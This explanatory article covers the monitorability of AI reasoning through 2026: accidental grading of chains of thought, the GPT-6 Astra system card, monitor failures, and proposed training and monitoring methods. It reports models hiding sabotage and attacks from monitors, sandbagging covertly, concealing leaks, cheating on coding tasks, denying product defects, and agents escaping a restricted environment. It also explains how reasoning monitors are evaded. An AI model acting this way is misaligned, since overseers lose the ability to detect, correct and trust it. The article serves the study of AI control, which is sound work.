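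OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had improved them. Its explanation is plausible, since a model can consider a hint without changing its answer. But some suspicion is reasonable when a developer drops the tests on which its new model did worse. The model's reasoning was also much shorter than GPT-5 Thinking's in exactly these two tests, and OpenAI's own findings suggest that shorter reasoning could be harder to monitor.

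Monitors had meanwhile moved into everyday use. According to AEI, a US think tank, the GPT-5 system card reported in 2025 that a monitor caught 84% of deceptive reasoning and that 81% of its flags were correct. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI later ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of records of their work. No real conversation triggered the most serious alert. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported and some they had not, but this doesn't show how much both missed.

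A good g-mean² is not enough for this kind of work. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example, with both rates at 0.9, reads 10,000 conversations, of which 10 contain misbehaviour. It would catch 9 of them and raise 999 false alarms. When misbehaviour is rare, the true negative rate has to be extremely close to 1 for people to be able to check every flag.

### Rewards that saw the reasoning

OpenAI repeated its commitment not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models when it introduced CoT-Control. Using a new automated scan, it later found that it had accidentally broken this commitment while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the reasoning. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 was unaffected and that it had found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected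 models.

OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outsiders before publication. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts in the relevant training stage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and got the same result. The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

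The remaining concern is one that a monitorability score can miss. Suppose that in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked the attempt down. The model might learn to stop writing such things without its reasoning changing in any other way. No score would change, because none of the tests checks for that remark. A monitor might still catch the model taking a harmful action, but the model's developers would have lost an early sign of its goals. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed such evidence at roughly 3%.

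The reviewer also warned against focusing only on accidents like this one. Rewarding answers creates indirect pressure, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on text from older ones, which may pass on whatever the older models learned to leave out.

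## GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability, September to December 2026

At the start of September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers several times before it produces a token. According to excerpts of the article in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, the technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The article said this wasn't necessarily a significant problem for Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

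Many safety researchers were alarmed, partly because OpenAI staff had co-written the 2025 position paper, which cited the same design as a possible threat to readable reasoning. As Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the story was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened in the July attack on Hugging Face.

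Some of the alarm came from confusing limited looping with a complete switch to latent reasoning. Kahn, for example, says that a looped Transformer's only readable output is its final answer. That would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in loops, but Astra still writes a chain of thought.

### How much depth is too much?

About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" that began with a misunderstanding. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture.

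This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", described the clarification as great news. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post written the day after the story, argues that a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. Its author guessed that Astra uses three or four loops.

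Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, replied that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose depth was adjustable but set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth with little or no further training, and whether the design would make it natural to increase the depth in later models. A developer could train a looped model mostly at a low depth and increase it afterwards, as Geiping's group did with its experimental model. An ordinary Transformer's depth can't be adjusted this way, because adding layers makes training slower and more expensive.

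It is unclear how far OpenAI could usefully increase the number of loops. According to the post's AI-written summary of the research, larger looped models have tended to use fewer loops. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, uses two, and some small models became unstable after a handful. None of these models is close to Astra's size, so the pattern is only weak evidence that OpenAI would gain little from more loops.

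Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the position paper, doubted that a limit on depth would help much. Experts in circuit complexity, the field that produced the proofs about what a Transformer can compute in one pass, had told him that such a limit is useful only if it is very low. Irving called a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", comparable to promising to monitor a chain of thought without saying how often the monitor is wrong.

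Researchers had previously been much more permissive. Fabien Roger had proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if it never performs more than 100,000 serial operations without putting its reasoning into words. He counted about 400 serial operations in one pass of GPT-3, so the model could have made 250 passes in a row without writing anything and stayed within his limit.

Experiments on open models give Irving some support. They suggest that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. If loops worked as well as new layers, doubling the depth would multiply that length by about six. Loops probably help less because they reuse the same weights, and the researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure. Even so, the effect of doubling the depth is not obviously small. Pachocki's answer shows that Astra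 hasn't moved most of its reasoning out of text, but leaves open how much more reasoning it can now do without writing.

### What Astra writes down

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, confirmed that monitorability had fallen. One of the largest changes was in controllability, the rate at which a model follows instructions about its own reasoning. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the rate was 60.9% for Astra, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In March, OpenAI had been reassured that no frontier model then exceeded 15.4%.

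In one physics problem, the models were told to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 debated whether to comply and then reasoned normally. Sol tried to do without letters and failed. Astra wrote a short, correct derivation entirely in alternating capital and small letters. In another case, Astra was told not to think about a trivia question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, evidently without needing the text to find the answer.

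The UK AI Security Institute found a similar change when it tested the model before release. These are the main comparisons between the two models:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths task it can do without writing (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
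| Deliberate mistakes caught from the reasoning alone, when told to avoid detection (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The limit in the third row may matter most. Ward and colleagues had estimated that it doubles about once a year, and the jump from Sol to Astra is slightly more than three doublings. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The institute also had little time and did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors.

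OpenAI repeated its standard monitorability tests, in which nobody asks the model to hide anything. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing at all, and the gap narrowed when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI compared the two models directly at medium reasoning effort, where Astra scored lower on almost every test.

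Longer reasoning did not close the gap in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other a patient's opinion in a health question. Astra's answers shifted in response to what the researchers had added, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of those additions. Turpin's group had seen the same thing in models from 2023, so this part of the decline is the return of an old problem. In a third test, on impossible coding tasks, Astra described its shortcuts more mildly than Sol did. OpenAI said this was consistent with more motivated reasoning but not necessarily deliberate.

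A few results improved. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Some other gains were less encouraging. In one test, Astra scored better because it hid a leak of confidential figures more clumsily, but OpenAI said Astra's intention to hide the leak was no weaker. A monitor that could see everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

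OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags, so the drop alone doesn't show how much Astra's behaviour improved. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that several of the system card's arguments for Astra's alignment depend on reading its chain of thought, which the card describes as less informative than before.

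### When the model has something to hide

OpenAI then told the models to misbehave without being noticed. In one set of tests, Astra had to sabotage a copy of an internal OpenAI service while doing a real coding task. It was much better than Sol at getting past a monitor that saw only its reasoning, especially when the researchers gave it step-by-step instructions. A sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions almost always caught it. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses was less reliable, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to bring in the security team.

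Astra sometimes concealed what it was doing without being told to. In another test, the researchers told it to attack a decoy system. A monitor reading its reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra that such a monitor existed, after which it caught substantially fewer. A monitor with full access still caught them all. Sol had not shown this tendency. This is the most damaging result for the position paper's argument from propensity, because Astra knew about the monitor but nobody had asked it to avoid it.

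Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to catch by looking at actions, since a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to. When they were also told to avoid detection, a specialised monitor reading the reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of coding tasks, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Its general-purpose production monitor caught almost none of either model's mistakes on the multiple-choice questions, so this weakness did not begin with Astra.

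The argument from necessity held up better. During coding tasks, OpenAI asked Astra to work secretly on unrelated maths problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with full access always detected the hidden work. OpenAI inferred that Astra can't conceal the reasoning it needs for a hard task, so the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning.

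*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference. A harmful task may require a lot of writing without requiring any that looks harmful, just as someone plotting a revolution can write down train schedules in a notebook the secret police will read, without mentioning the revolution. The monitor in OpenAI's test was also looking specifically for irrelevant maths, which is easy to recognise. The test is good evidence against a hidden code, but it doesn't show that hard tasks always produce incriminating text.

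### A monitor that did worse with more to read

A later test suggests that a monitor can miss more violations when it sees GPT-6 Astra's reasoning along with a record of its actions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise. The newer model missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

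In 2025, Baker's group had found the opposite, that reading the reasoning made a monitor far more reliable, but the model in that study had openly described its plans. Reasoning that makes an action sound legitimate could lead a monitor to pass what it would otherwise have flagged. But nobody has shown that this happened. OpenAI's system card does not explain why the monitor did worse or give the number of records compared, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

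The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have done better or worse. The finding applies only to one pair of related models in one simulation. Still, it gives developers a reason to test whether a particular monitor does better with the reasoning before they include it.

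Written reasoning still revealed things that actions could not. Exame describes a November study in which OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The rate ranged across models from 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, and from 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Overseers would struggle to learn this any other way. The finding also means that good behaviour in a test may be a less reliable guide to behaviour in use.

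### What caused the decline?

OpenAI's researchers first attributed the decline mainly to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, by then at OpenAI, said they believed it came from a jump in intelligence and not from architecture or direct training pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki gave three reasons in his essay *An Alien Mind*: better pretraining lets models do more without writing, models are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they now work in settings where reasoning is mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text they train from the text they try to leave alone.

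*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability explains the whole decline in monitorability. Its author would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to manage maths tasks of five to nine minutes without writing out its reasoning, well short of the institute's figure of 30.9 minutes. The post suggests other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the reasoning and pretraining text that discusses how laboratories monitor their models. None of these is established. Capability alone would be the most worrying explanation, because developers would have no mistake to correct.

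The evidence changed most on the effects of reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI had reported that controllability falls with more reinforcement learning. In September, Korbak said that Astra's controllability had risen during this training, which had not happened with earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since the sharp fall reported in March was in a small open model training on maths, while newer models learn in settings where they must also communicate and follow instructions. Learning in those settings could teach a skill that carries over to the reasoning. Whatever the explanation, developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning makes concealment harder.

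On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of how training had changed between GPT-5 and Astra, covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by models. According to Inc. Russia, the study found that models can increasingly solve complex tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps. It linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to capability. This explanation is broader than the one Korbak gave in September, but it doesn't mean that Astra's loops caused most of the loss.

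There is a plausible route for each of the four factors:

| Factor | How it could reduce monitorability |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | A stronger model can do more in a single pass |
| Architecture | Loops allow more computation before each token |
| Reinforcement learning | A model may learn to control what it writes |
| Data written by models | A new model may copy what older ones learned to leave out |

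OpenAI's two main measures, no-CoT capability and controllability, capture these changes only indirectly. Solving a maths problem without written reasoning is different from planning sabotage without it, and a model that can avoid a word on request may not tend to hide anything. In some of OpenAI's tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. The researchers therefore treated the measures as indirect signs of risk. Korbak had found the two strongly correlated over several generations of models, which makes them useful as warnings but not independent evidence.

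### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers had mostly tried to protect the chain of thought by leaving it alone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further stage of training to make the reasoning more informative, by rewarding reasoning that helps predict the model's own output, whatever that output is. An earlier method, which rewarded a model whenever a monitor judged it correctly, had given only limited gains and required developers to decide in advance what the monitor should look for.

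For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought, z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub>, each followed by an output, o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>n</sub>. A chain earns this reward:

r<sub>i</sub> = [log p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>i</sub>) − log average<sub>k</sub> p(o<sub>i</sub> | x, z<sub>k</sub>)] / length of o<sub>i</sub>

The first term measures how probable the output is after its own chain of thought. The second measures the same output's average probability across all the chains written for that prompt. Suppose there are four chains and an output of one token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.275 and the reward is about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is zero, because the chain adds no information about the output beyond what the prompt provides.

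A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs perfectly. To discourage that, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so the words should keep roughly the meaning they had before training. The method also caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so most of the pressure falls on the least informative ones.

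The group tested this on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor, much like the penalised model in Baker's experiment. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Genuine solutions | Cheating caught | Honest attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
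| Information reward with the penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The full method made cheating less common and easier to detect, with few false alarms. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Most of the improvement came from what the group calls "replacement", in which the model writes different reasoning that leads to honest code. "Revelation", in which the model still cheats but discloses it, seems to explain the smaller improvement in detection.

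In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a customer-service model that had learned to conceal product defects after training on documents about monitoring. It denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of them, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The original documents contained no examples of concealed reasoning, which makes it more plausible that writing about monitoring in ordinary training data could affect a model, though it doesn't show that this happened to Astra.

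The method also restored some of the monitorability lost by training a model to reason briefly. On one set of science questions it recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in tokens. On competition maths it recovered only 23.6% of the loss. In models whose monitorability had not been deliberately reduced, it made unsafe answers easier for monitors to predict but tended to lengthen the reasoning, so a developer trying to save computation would lose some of that saving.

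These experiments used open models, mostly with failures the researchers had induced, so they do not yet show that the method would work on Astra. The method also puts direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI and others have tried to avoid since o1. Anwar and colleagues argue that their version is safer because it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. That distinction is sensible, and on science questions they found no meaningful rise in controllability after allowing for length. They have not yet tested whether the gains survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

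### Beyond the chain of thought

OpenAI had already begun looking for other methods. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra's results show the importance of auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought. The system card mentions monitoring the network's internal activity and training models to confess what they have done.

By October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI was combining several monitoring methods. Probes first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more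 than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, although OpenAI built the system after studying that attack. In September, the monitoring also caught a new breach within 15 minutes, when a model in training reached the live internet.

OpenAI staff disagreed about how much effort to put into preserving readable reasoning. Joshua Achiam called it too fragile to rely on in the long term and opposed making legibility a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful safeguard is worth keeping until there is a replacement. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that tools for reading a network's internal activity would overtake chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt thought this might happen only because the chains of thought had lost nearly all their value.

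Several researchers wanted companies to agree on limits before competition decided the matter for them. Jasmine Wang called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding "neuralese", and Korbak wanted them to promise never to train a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable language model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, argued that goodwill would not be enough and a standard would need careful technical specifications. The argument over Astra shows why, since a ban on loops would catch a shallow looped model but permit a very deep ordinary one, and a limit on depth would miss a model that learns to do more with the same number of steps.

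Pachocki went further and proposed mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. In the system card, OpenAI made the narrower promise that it would not accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a future model has crossed it.
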